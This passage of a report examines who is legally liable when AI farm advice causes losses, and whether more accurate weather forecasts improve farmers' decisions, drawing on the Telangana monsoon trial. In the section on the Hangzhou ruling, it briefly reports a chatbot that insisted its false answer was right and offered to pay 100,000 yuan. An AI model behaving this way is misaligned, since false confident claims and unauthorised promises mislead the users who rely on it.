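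Farmers can't easily buy this protection themselves. Crop insurance generally covers losses from bad weather, pests and disease. India's public scheme excludes preventable risks, and an insurer could argue that spraying the wrong chemical is one. Most individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, doubts that one person misled by ChatGPT would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI.

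A duty to pay also gives the provider a reason to be careful. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. This is the cost-loss rule, applied to the person who creates the risk. Suppose an agronomist can check a herbicide answer for 5 cents, and one unchecked answer in a thousand destroys 100 dollars of crop. The expected loss is 10 cents per unchecked answer, so the check is worth making, but a provider that never pays for dead crops saves 5 cents by skipping it.

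The same reasoning can count against the farmer. Mr Wu could have protected his sesame with an inexpensive test strip, and some legal economists would leave a loss with whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. But every farmer would have to run that test before every new spray, while a developer can write one rule that stops the AI from recommending herbicides unsuited to the crop the farmer names.

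A harder objection is that neighbours, dealers and extension workers also give bad advice and seldom pay for the harm. A rule that covered only chatbots would hold them to a higher standard than the advisers they replace. Supporters can answer that a neighbour's mistake spoils one or two fields, while a chatbot can repeat a mistake to thousands of people. A separate question is whether the threat of paying compensation makes services safer or drives them away. The compensation a farmer can claim depends on the country, the kind of loss, and often whether the advice was free.

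### What the small print can exclude

English law has the fullest recent guidance on AI and civil liability. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026), a legal statement on unintended harm. The statement does not bind any court, as *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (Morgan, 2026) explains, and few such claims have reached judges. Courts in India and Kenya, whose law grew out of English law, may find its reasoning useful.

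The statement says contracts will probably settle most disputes between the companies that build and sell AI, according to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. A contract helps a farmer much less, because the provider wrote it. Terms of use commonly say the provider doesn't guarantee accuracy, and may require disputes to be heard in a court on another continent.

A farmer asks a dealer for something to kill weeds in sesame and buys what the dealer recommends. English and Indian sale-of-goods law both imply a promise that the product is reasonably fit for the purpose the buyer described, if the buyer relied on the seller's skill. If the crop dies, the farmer has a straightforward claim against the dealer. If a chatbot had recommended the same product, fomesafen, and the farmer had asked the dealer for it by name, he would probably have no such claim, because he didn't rely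 on the dealer's skill.

English law also limits disclaimers, but it protects farmers less than consumers. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 defines a consumer as someone acting mainly outside their trade, so a farmer asking about a crop he sells doesn't qualify. He has to rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets a business exclude liability for negligent damage to property only if the exclusion is reasonable.

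The House of Lords applied that test to professional advice in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990). A surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who relied on the valuation. The surveyor missed a badly supported chimney, which later collapsed. Lord Griffiths asked whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear the loss, since surveyors can insure. The court held the disclaimer unreasonable.

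Those questions come close to defining a vulnerable user, so a smallholder could reasonably argue that a disclaimer in small print should not defeat his claim. The provider would reply that the house buyer had paid for the valuation, while the farmer paid nothing. Wong argues that a human adviser who gives detailed advice for a fee should still owe some duty despite a general disclaimer, and that courts should treat chatbots similarly. That comparison is also weaker for a free service, because the human adviser is paid.

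### When a provider owes the farmer care

Without a useful contract, the farmer's main option is to sue for negligence. He must show that the provider owed him a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused a foreseeable loss.

Whether a duty exists depends on how specialised the product is. Under the UK statement, as A&O Shearman describes it, the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee or that nobody had tested well, and because such a model has so many uses, foreseeability may be hard to prove. The developer of a service built for farmers, such as FarmerChat, therefore looks easier to sue than the developer of a general chatbot like the one Wu used, even though agronomists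 review FarmerChat's answers and not the chatbot's.

The law could penalise diligence in another way, because a developer that has issued updates to deal with risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman call this somewhat surprising but expect little harm from it, because withholding a needed fix makes a loss more likely and risks breaching any duty the developer does owe.

When the harm comes from words, the farmer may have to show that the provider made the statement or adopted it as its own. The farmer cannot sue the AI, because it is not a legal person. Slaughter and May, another law firm, explain that a business is probably responsible for a chatbot that it presents as communicating on its behalf, but that a person who merely passes on output labelled as AI-generated, with no view on whether it is true, probably is not. A seed company that puts its name on an advice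 line would probably be responsible for its advice. A notice that answers come from AI and that nobody has reviewed them helps the provider of a general chatbot, though the provider may still have made an implied claim about how it developed or tested the system.

The farmer must then show carelessness. Slaughter and May's summary focuses on decisions in design, testing and deployment, not on the wrong answer itself. One bad dose doesn't prove negligence. Developers' accuracy tests could become important evidence. Suppose a company's own tests showed that its model gave unsupported doses even with the right official text, as Reza and colleagues found for every model they tested. If the company then released the product to farmers without safeguards, it would find it hard to argue that a wrong dose was unforeseeable.

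A farmer may be better off getting AI advice through a person than directly. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writes that an employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI, although nobody can be liable in this way for the AI's own conduct. If an extension worker for a private company passes on a chatbot's herbicide plan without checking it, the farmer can pursue the employer for the worker's carelessness. According to the UK statement, a professional might also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. An adviser who misidentifies a disease that a widely used photo app would have recognised could one day face that argument.

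### A dead crop and a poor price are different losses

English courts readily award compensation for careless damage to property, but they are wary of claims for financial loss alone. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), the standard example, contractors cut a power cable and shut down a factory's furnace. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on four further batches it could have melted while the power was off. The court reasoned that a careless act can cost so many people money that allowing such claims would leave liability with no natural limit.

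Wu's sesame is like the metal in the furnace, because the plants existed and the spray killed them. Most losses from advice that goes wrong are more like the four lost batches.

| Wrong advice | What the farmer loses | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| A herbicide that kills the crop | Plants in the ground | Property damage |
| "Wait to sow", but the early rains were good | Part of the harvest she could have had | Economic |
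| "Sell now", but prices rise the next week | The difference in price | Economic |
| Wrong deadline for a subsidy | The payment | Economic |

To recover an economic loss, the farmer usually has to prove that the provider assumed responsibility for the accuracy of what it told him and that he reasonably relied on it. The House of Lords established this exception in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which a bank that had given a careless credit reference escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility for it. A similar notice on a chatbot would probably protect the provider, unless a court found the notice unreasonable under the 1977 Act.

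Some American scholars want to loosen the rule for AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic injury when a general-purpose model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That would help the victim of an AI that commits something like fraud, but probably not a farmer whose chatbot simply got the rain forecast wrong.

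### Two people who sued over a chatbot's answer

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that a traveller could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied in time but got no refund.

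Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that an airline owes its customers a duty of care, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because the airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

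In an email to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It is also an easier case than a farmer's would be. Moffatt was a paying customer, the airline knew its own refund policy, and a screenshot recorded the chatbot's answer. A farmer using a free app has paid nothing, and the right answer depends on a field the provider has never seen.

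The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a free chatbot, in a ruling that Chinese media reported in January 2026 as the country's first on an AI "hallucination". A user surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan.

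The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, because it is not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to make one. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. The court considered that the company had taken reasonable care by displaying warnings that answers might be wrong and using accepted techniques to improve accuracy. Liang had not shown any real loss, or that the false answer had changed any decision.

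Wu's case would be stronger than Liang's on loss and reliance, because he sprayed what the app recommended and the crop died. Fault would be harder to prove. His lawyer could argue that a warning in small type was not enough for advice on herbicides, and that the company should have taken more care with questions where a wrong answer can destroy a crop than with questions about a campus.

### When an AI system counts as a product

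A person claiming for a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness, but chatbot users in the UK can almost never bring such a claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies only where the AI is part of a physical product, and it covers damage to private property but not business property. A farmer could not use it even if a spraying drone with built-in AI damaged his crop by spraying the wrong plants, because he grew the crop to sell. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, announced in July 2025 that it would reconsider how the law treats software.

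The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes much further. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Free software is covered too if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable use and the specific needs of its intended users. Those tests would suit the vulnerable users of a farming app well.

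The directive compensates damage to property, but not to "property used exclusively for professional purposes", which excludes a field of sesame grown for sale. A smallholder whose family eats part of the maize she grows has a better argument, because her crop isn't exclusively professional and the directive's preamble supports compensation for property with mixed uses. It is unclear how a court would treat a field from which the family eats one sack in ten. The exclusion doesn't apply to personal injury. If a chatbot's advice about mixing pesticides poisoned a farmer and killed the crop he was growing for sale, he could claim for his illness but not for the crop.

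A second difficulty is deciding whether the fault lies in the software or in the information. The preamble states that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the column. The farmer could reply that the chatbot's purpose is to compose answers, so a tendency to invent doses is a fault in the software itself. No court has yet settled this under the new directive.

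The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it gives manufacturers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Its rules concern products on the European market, so they do little for farmers outside the EU, including the Kenyan, Ethiopian and Indian farmers who use the largest purpose-built services.

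### Indian consumer law and the price of free advice

Indian farmers have a long record of suing suppliers and winning. In the Supreme Court of India's *National Seeds Corpn. Ltd. Vs M. Madhusudhan Reddy* (2012), farmers in Andhra Pradesh blamed defective seed from a state-owned company for crops that had failed or yielded little. The company argued that the farmers were not consumers, since they grew crops to sell, and that they should use the seed law instead.

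The court ruled for the farmers because they had paid for the seed, which made them consumers with the same remedies as anyone else. The seed law punishes sellers of bad seed but doesn't compensate farmers for lost crops, as Deccan Herald's *File complaint over seed quality* notes in its account of the ruling. In 2020 the court extended this protection to a farmer who had bought 750 kilograms of wet musli, a medicinal root, at 400 rupees a kilogram from a company that agreed to buy back the harvest. *Farmer Entering Into Buyback Transaction With Seed Company Is A 'Consumer'* (Kini, 2020) quotes the judges as saying that excluding such farmers would make "a complete mockery" of the consumer statute's purpose.

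India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 keeps this approach for goods. Section 2 (Parliament of India, 2019) excludes people who buy for a commercial purpose, but the government's National Consumer Helpline explains that a person who uses the goods exclusively to earn a livelihood by self-employment still counts as a consumer. A smallholder who buys seed or pesticide is therefore protected, unlike one in the EU.

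A different exclusion matters for users of FarmerChat or a free general chatbot, because a person who receives a service free of charge is not a consumer under the Act. Someone in Wu's position in India would have paid only for the chemicals, which worked as their makers intended, and not for the faulty advice.

There may be a way round this. In *Indian Medical Association v. V. P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court allowed patients treated for free to claim if the hospital charged other patients, because those fees supported the free care. A farmer on the free tier of an app that sells subscriptions could argue the same. The argument would fit a commercial chatbot better than a charity's, such as Digital Green's, which has no paying farmers.

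Paying for advice might not settle the matter either. The livelihood exception mentions goods that a person buys and uses, but not services. A provider could argue that a farmer who subscribes to an advisory service for his cash crop is using it for a commercial purpose. Courts may well reject that argument, given how they treated the seed buyers, but the wording leaves the point open to dispute. A farmer who buys fertiliser from an agent who used a chatbot to recommend it has the clearest position, because the advice came with a sale of goods.

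### When the adviser is the government

Governments run the largest advisory services and often have special legal protection. In November 1980 a storm off New England drowned several fishermen who had gone out relying on a milder forecast. A weather buoy that should have supplied wind readings had been faulty for months. The families sued the US government, and the trial judge found it negligent for failing to repair the buoy or warn mariners that its readings were missing.

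In *Brown v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court reversed the decision. People can sue the United States for negligence, but not over "discretionary" functions, meaning choices that involve official judgment about policy. The court held that decisions about how much to spend on buoys and how far to rely on them were choices of this kind. It also considered many weather predictions debatable, and thought judges should be slow to second-guess the officials who make them. The families got nothing, although the trial judge had found that somebody was careless.

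That ruling rests on an American statute, so it doesn't decide what would happen elsewhere. The UK statement leaves out questions specific to public authorities. In India, the farmers who received the 2025 monsoon forecasts paid nothing for them, so consumer law would be a poor route for a claim even if the government raised no defence of its own. A farmer would also struggle to show that a probability was wrong. A message giving a 70 percent chance that the rains would arrive by a certain date allows for them to be late three times in ten. To show carelessness, the farmer would need the record of all the forecasts and evidence that the ministry should have noticed they were poorly calibrated.

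### What the farmer has to prove

Even if the law favors him, a farmer needs evidence of what the chatbot told him. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a farmer who asked by voice on a shared phone may have no record, and the provider may have deleted the conversation.

English courts can make allowances for missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had breached its duty by failing to measure the noise on its ships, so the court judged a deafened crewman's evidence generously. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the UK statement suggests that a court might do the same where a developer should have recorded inputs but did not. That helps only if the developer had a duty to keep the records. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises claimants to consider early whether evidence such as logs and testing documents exists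 and can be preserved, which is easier for a company with lawyers than for a smallholder in mid-season.

Experts can ask the chatbot the same question again, and the UK statement mentions simulations with different inputs or safeguards as possible evidence. But the developer may have replaced the model by then, and even the same model can answer differently each time. Suppose an expert asks 1,000 times and gets the lethal plan only twice. The provider could argue that the farmer's story is improbable, but at that rate about 2,000 of every million users who ask the question would get the lethal plan, and those who come forward with dead crops are more likely than other users to have received it. The test is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's error rate than of what it told one farmer.

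Bad weather is often the hardest problem. The farmer must usually show that he would not have lost the crop but for the wrong advice, on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Suppose 10 farmers in 100 lose most of their crop in an ordinary year, and bad sowing advice raises that to 15 without saving anyone. Five of the 15 owe their loss to the advice, but nobody can tell which five. Each has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so on these figures alone a court would reject all 15 claims. If the advice had raised the number to 25, each farmer's chance would be 60 percent, and the court could compensate all 25, including the ten who would have lost their crop anyway. Write p₀ for the ordinary rate of loss and p₁ for the rate with the advice. The chance that the advice caused a particular loss is

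(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

which exceeds one half only when p₁ is more than twice p₀. An advisory system can therefore cause many losses and never lose a case, as long as it doesn't double the risk.

Courts have relaxed the rule for some victims. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and science could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held it enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman report that English courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury, so a farmer suing over a failed crop would be asking a court to extend it. The UK statement also discusses a rule for harm to which several wrongdoers have each contributed. That rule might help a farmer sue both a chatbot's provider and a careless dealer, but it would not apply if the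 only other cause were a drought.

Indian seed cases show this problem in farming. In *National Seeds*, the company objected that nobody had tested the seed in a laboratory. The Supreme Court replied that farmers sow the seed they buy and can't be expected to keep some back for testing. Consumer bodies have followed that reasoning. In a later case reproduced on CaseMine, the seller presented evidence that insects were to blame and that the seed was 95 to 98 percent pure. The district forum still rejected the argument that it could infer nothing without a seed test.

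Farmers don't always win these arguments. One farmer lost a case against the Haryana Seeds Development Corporation, decided by Thakker (2005) and another Supreme Court judge, after experts linked the uneven crop to possible causes other than the seed, such as water and soil. Courts can also award partial compensation. Verdictum's *No Complete Deficiency Of Service* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court released half of the compensation to groundnut farmers, finding that some pods had partly developed. Awarding half when the cause is doubtful is closer to the one-in-three arithmetic than an all-or-nothing rule is, though the court didn't describe its decision that way.

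The EU directive gives claimants the most help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. They would help a farmer whose sesame died overnight, but the directive does not cover his crop.

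Finally, the provider can say that the farmer should have checked. English courts can reduce damages when the victim was partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the UK statement's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. A farmer who didn't know the herbicide was dangerous is much less at fault than that driver. Enyo Law adds that courts are less likely to blame a non-commercial user than a commercial one. A smallholder who sells his crop might count as commercial, although he may be no better able to check the advice than a home gardener.

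A court would probably ask why Wu didn't read the label or spray one strip first. It might also ask whether he had any reason to, after a year of good answers from the app. Rivers saw no reason for Moffatt to doubt one part of a website more than another, but Wu, unlike an airline passenger, had a township agronomist to ask.

Even a farmer who wins a claim may have trouble collecting. Professional indemnity insurance normally pays when a client sues a business for negligent advice. According to Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025), this insurance typically doesn't pay when an AI system gave the misinformation directly to the customer. A large technology company could pay from its own funds. A small start-up or a charity that charges farmers nothing might have to close before it could pay.

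## Does a more accurate system lead to better decisions?

An accuracy test matters to a farmer only if a more accurate system leads her to better decisions, and it may not. The system may be more accurate only about weather that doesn't affect her choice. She may already have guessed correctly without it, or she may not believe its message. Even if she acts on the message sensibly, she may lose the crop to something it didn't cover.

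### Two weather models and three decisions

Researchers can test part of this question without involving farmers. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Kornelius Raeth and Nicole Ludwig had simulated users act on two models' forecasts for Europe throughout 2021. One model was the physics-based ensemble from ECMWF, the European weather centre, and the other was ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model trained on past weather. Each model produced 50 forecasts for every day up to 15 days ahead. Each user chose the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 forecasts, then paid what that action cost in the actual weather.

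In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect her plants. The plants die below a certain temperature, which the researchers set anywhere from −4 to 4°C, and are safe if the temperature stays at least three degrees above that. A second setting determines how much worse it is to miss a frost than to protect the plants needlessly. At a setting of 0.6, for example, a grower who has ruled out temperatures between the deadly and safe ranges should protect her plants once the chance of a killing frost passes 40 percent.

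The two models scored nearly the same on the standard accuracy measure for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead. But using the AI model instead of the other lowered costs by up to 15 percent for growers with hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, and raised them by up to 11 percent for growers with tender plants. The accuracy score averages over all temperatures, but a grower needs the forecast to be right only around the temperature that kills her plants.

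The models also differed in decision calibration. With the AI model, the gap between expected and actual costs was up to 19 percent smaller for hardy plants but up to 15 percent larger for tender ones. A grower who trusts the wrong model for her plants may therefore also set aside too little money for her losses.

The heat task has the same form. City officials decide whether to protect people from temperatures of 30 to 38°C. The accuracy scores again looked similar. For forecasts ten days ahead, the AI model cut officials' costs by up to 9 percent when the danger threshold was high, and it did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

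In the wind task, the choice of model hardly mattered. The owner of a wind farm promises to deliver a certain amount of power, earns more for promising more, and has to buy expensive power to cover any shortfall. One day ahead, ECMWF's model scored better on accuracy, but owners who used the AI model paid slightly less. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that the differences were small because the owner's decision depends on the whole range of possible wind speeds, and errors cost about the same everywhere in that range. If so, an overall accuracy score is a fair guide for decisions like this one but a poor guide for those that depend on a single threshold. Sowing and spraying decisions are usually closer to the frost task.

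These results have limits. The researchers invented the costs, since they couldn't find real decision makers who had published theirs. The differences of 15 and 11 percent are the largest among many combinations of settings. The researchers graded each model against a different record of the weather, which may explain some of these differences. The simulated users believed every forecast and acted on it perfectly, which real farmers don't do.

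### A forecast for 250 villages

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, about 80 percent of the year's rain falls during the monsoon, and before it comes, farmers have to decide what to plant. The monsoon arrives in early to mid June on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. A three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent, even if the season's total rainfall is the same.

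India's official monsoon forecasts have been little help to farmers. About two weeks ahead, the India Meteorological Department predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date has almost no correlation with when the rains reach other places. The department also forecasts the season's total rainfall. The economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry (2019) compared how the same farmers behaved in years with different official forecasts. They found the forecasts remarkably inaccurate, with no correlation to actual rainfall in much of the country, but argued that accurate ones could bring very large gains.

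Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested that idea with a better forecast. It came from a statistical method, developed by Germany's Potsdam Institute, that uses climate data from the preceding months to predict about 40 days ahead when the monsoon will reach Telangana. Applied to the years 1965 to 2015, the method was right 73 percent of the time. Farmers heard this as a track record of being within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, and in all of the past ten.

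The researchers chose 250 villages with little irrigation in two districts, Medak and Mahabubnagar, and interviewed about five farming households in each village. They randomly chose 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to be offered neither. ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the region know well, helped deliver the offers. More than 85 percent of the farmers who received an offer accepted it.

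The trial's most useful feature is that the researchers recorded each farmer's expectations about the monsoon before any forecasts went out. Each farmer spread ten beans over a calendar of kartes, local periods of about two weeks, putting more beans where he thought the rains were more likely to start. Some farmers expected the monsoon as much as four weeks earlier than others. Among those who got no forecast, farmers who expected a later monsoon had invested less by the end of the season.

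In May 2022 the forecast was for an average year, with the rains starting between 11 and 19 June, then a dry spell, then continuous rain from the end of the month. When the researchers repeated the bean exercise about two weeks later, farmers in the control villages were wrong about the date by about ten days on average. The forecast reduced that error by 26 percent, a modest change of about two and a half days. Farmers gave weight to both the forecast and their own judgement, which is reasonable when the forecast has been wrong in about one year in four.

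The same message was bad news for some farmers and good news for others, so Burlig and colleagues divided the farmers into thirds by what they had expected and compared each third with control farmers who had expected the same.

| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Investment index | Farm profit | Welfare index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain (the forecast was bad news) | −22% | −9% | −0.08 SD | −$401 | +0.14 SD |
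| Rain at about the forecast time | −3% | −4% | +0.03 SD | −$119 | 0.00 SD |
| Late rain (the forecast was good news) | +21% | +31% | +0.31 SD | −$65 | +0.05 SD |

The farmers who had expected late rain reacted most. They planted more land, spent more on fertiliser and labour, and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. Those who had expected early rain planted less. More of them may also have run a business outside farming, although that result could be due to chance. The farmers who had been right changed almost nothing, as the cost-loss model predicts.

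The forecast had almost no effect on average investment because it led a third of the farmers to expand and another third to cut back, and these changes cancelled out. Trials of farm advice usually measure whether more people adopted the recommended practice. Such a trial would have missed these changes and made the forecast look useless.

### The flood and the insurance

The extra investment did not clearly increase the pessimists' profits. Heavy floods hit Telangana in early July, and more than half of the farmers in the study reported losing crops to them. The forecast had been right about when the rains would start but did not cover how heavy they would be later. Farmers who had responded to the good news by planting more land and more valuable crops had more to lose in the floods.

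Among the 46 percent of farmers who reported no flood losses, the results are closer to what the theory predicts. The pessimists who got the forecast harvested 57 percent more than similar farmers in the control group, and their profit was 498 dollars higher. The harvest difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the profit difference could be, since its 95 percent range runs from about 500 dollars lower to about 1,500 dollars higher. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison before the trial, so it is better to treat it as an explanation than as a finding.

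Farm profit alone would suggest that the forecast hurt the optimists, the group it seems to have helped most. They planted less and earned 401 dollars less from farming, though the drop in profit was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But their welfare index, which combines food, other spending, assets, livestock and savings minus debts, rose by 0.14 standard deviations, more than in either other group. Income from outside the farm may explain part of this rise.

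Across all farmers, the welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers compare this with 0.02 for emergency loans and 0.11 for an irrigation scheme, both far more expensive. Food consumption rose by 7 percent, or 87 cents per person over 30 days, but this result is much weaker after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Accepting results at that level of evidence would mean expecting about a quarter of them to be false. The rise in the welfare index is only just significant at the usual 5 percent level. The forecast probably brought a small real gain, but the evidence is not strong.

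The insurance villages help explain how the forecast worked. The policy paid out if the monsoon came at least 15 days late, up to about $190 for a delay of 30 days or more. Buying it did not change when farmers expected rain, so the shift in beliefs in the forecast villages came from the information, not from the attention of a visiting team. Insurance raised investment by 0.24 standard deviations among farmers who expected early rain and 0.17 among those who expected average rain, but did not raise it among those who expected late rain.

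Farmers who expect a bad season see little reason to spend more on it, even if insurance would cover some of their losses. Insurance therefore encouraged spending among farmers who had expected a better season than they got, while the forecast encouraged it among those who had expected a worse one. The flood hit the insurance group especially hard, so the trial can't show which product left farmers better off.

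The most important limit on all these results is that the trial covered only one season, and the forecast was right that season. A method that is right 73 percent of the time will eventually forecast average rain for a village in a year when the rain comes late. A pessimistic farmer who planted more cotton because of that forecast would lose more than if he had kept to his own view. If a correct forecast raises welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, the average effect over many years stays positive unless a wrong one lowers welfare by more than 0.16 (0.73 × 0.06 / 0.27). That threshold is more than twice the gain from a correct forecast, but nobody measured the harm from a wrong one in Telangana.

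### How the gains grew in the retelling

Public accounts of this research describe much larger effects. In *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, a September post on Google's blog, Graham and Hoyer (2025) wrote that a University of Chicago study had found "an almost doubling" of farmers' annual income, but they did not name the study. An article from The Hindu, which the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth carries on its website, also says that early forecasts "nearly doubled" incomes.

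Graham and Hoyer describe a study in which an accurate forecast about a month ahead let farmers align their decisions with the weather. This is almost certainly the Telangana trial, because Amir Jina, one of its researchers, used nearly the same words about its 250 villages in the university's announcement. The announcement made no claim about income.

None of the trial's main results comes close to a doubling. The largest profit gain for any group was 498 dollars, among pessimists who escaped the flood. That is 47 percent of the control group's average and could be due to chance. If the gain in food consumption lasted all year, it would be worth about 52 dollars to a family of five. Savings minus debts rose by 184 dollars on average, but that estimate is also imprecise.

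The other figure, 560 dollars, appears in the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, where chief economist Indermit Gill writes that AI weather forecasts in Telangana "produced savings of as much as $560 per small farmer". A news agency story in Telangana Today, *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026), quotes a fuller sentence from the report. According to that sentence, some farmers increased their farm spending by as much as a third, and others had "net savings" of up to 560 dollars. The sentence cites a 2025 study in Medak and Mahabubnagar, the two districts of the trial.

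The increase of a third matches the trial. The October 2025 paper gives 31 percent for farmers who had expected late rain, and Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) gives 34 percent, probably from another draft. The 560 dollars is not among the paper's main results and may be an estimate for one group of farmers in a different draft. In the paper, "net savings" means a household's savings minus its debts, so a rise could come from borrowing less, as it mostly did in the trial. Readers of the foreword would more naturally take "savings" to mean that farmers cut their costs.

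Deccan Chronicle then reversed the finding, reporting that some farmers had cut their costs by as much as a third when the forecast was favourable. It also described the work as an effort by the state's agriculture department.

These accounts all credit AI, but the Telangana forecast came from a statistical method published in 2016, not from one of the new AI weather models. The trial supports the idea that an accurate early forecast is useful, however it is made. It can't show that the AI forecasts farmers received in 2025 were accurate enough to have the same effect.

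### From 250 villages to 38 million phones

For the 2025 monsoon, a University of Chicago team tested how well seven weather models predicted the start of the rains in nearly 60 past seasons. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, the best were Google's NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with atmospheric physics, and AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF. The agriculture ministry's messages blended both models' forecasts with past rainfall records.

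NeuralGCM was trained on decades of past weather, so the fairest test is a season outside its training data, and 2025 was a good one. The monsoon reached southern India early, and most people expected it to be early elsewhere. It advanced for about a week, then stopped for nearly three weeks. The blended forecast predicted the pause, and the Innovation Commission reports that farmers received no other forecast of it.

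If farmers elsewhere responded as those in Telangana did, this was the kind of year in which a forecast could help most. Many farmers had just seen news of early rain in the south, and an accurate message could stop them sowing too soon. An equally accurate forecast that only confirmed what everybody expected would have been worth much less. But one well-predicted pause can't show whether the stated probabilities were calibrated across thousands of places and several years.

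It is harder to tell whether the messages improved decisions, because the ministry sent them to farmers in all 13 states at once. Precision Development (PxD) explains in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025* that only Odisha offers a randomized comparison. Odisha's government also has a voice service, and the researchers randomly chose 57 blocks (groups of villages) where farmers would get the forecast as both a recorded call and a text. Farmers in another 61 blocks got only the text. PxD then surveyed 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second.

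Both groups received a forecast, so this design can measure what a phone call adds to a text message but not the value of the forecast itself. If the two groups planted the same way, the call might have added nothing because the text was enough, or because neither message had any effect.

The comparison is also too small to tell us much about harvests. If a tenth of the variation between farmers lies between blocks, the surveys could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points or more in the share of farmers who changed a planting decision. If yields vary as much as cotton yields did in the Gujarat phone-advice trial, the surveys could reliably detect a yield difference only if it were about 14 percent or more. None of the earlier trials found a difference that large between farmers with an advice service and farmers without one.

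PxD also planned larger phone surveys of 15,000 farmers in Odisha, 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar, to ask whether they remembered the forecast, understood it and used it. Its registry lists the experiment as completed but has no results. The only published shares are the 31 to 52 percent of surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar who said they had changed their plans. Those surveys had no comparison group, and many farmers would have changed their plans anyway because the monsoon stalled for three weeks that year.

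The Odisha survey needs one more correction because PxD deliberately drew 70 percent of its sample from farmers who had picked up and listened to more calls than average the year before. These farmers are more likely to remember the calls, so the raw share who recalled the forecast would overstate the share among all farmers. Researchers can correct this by giving the less engaged farmers more weight.

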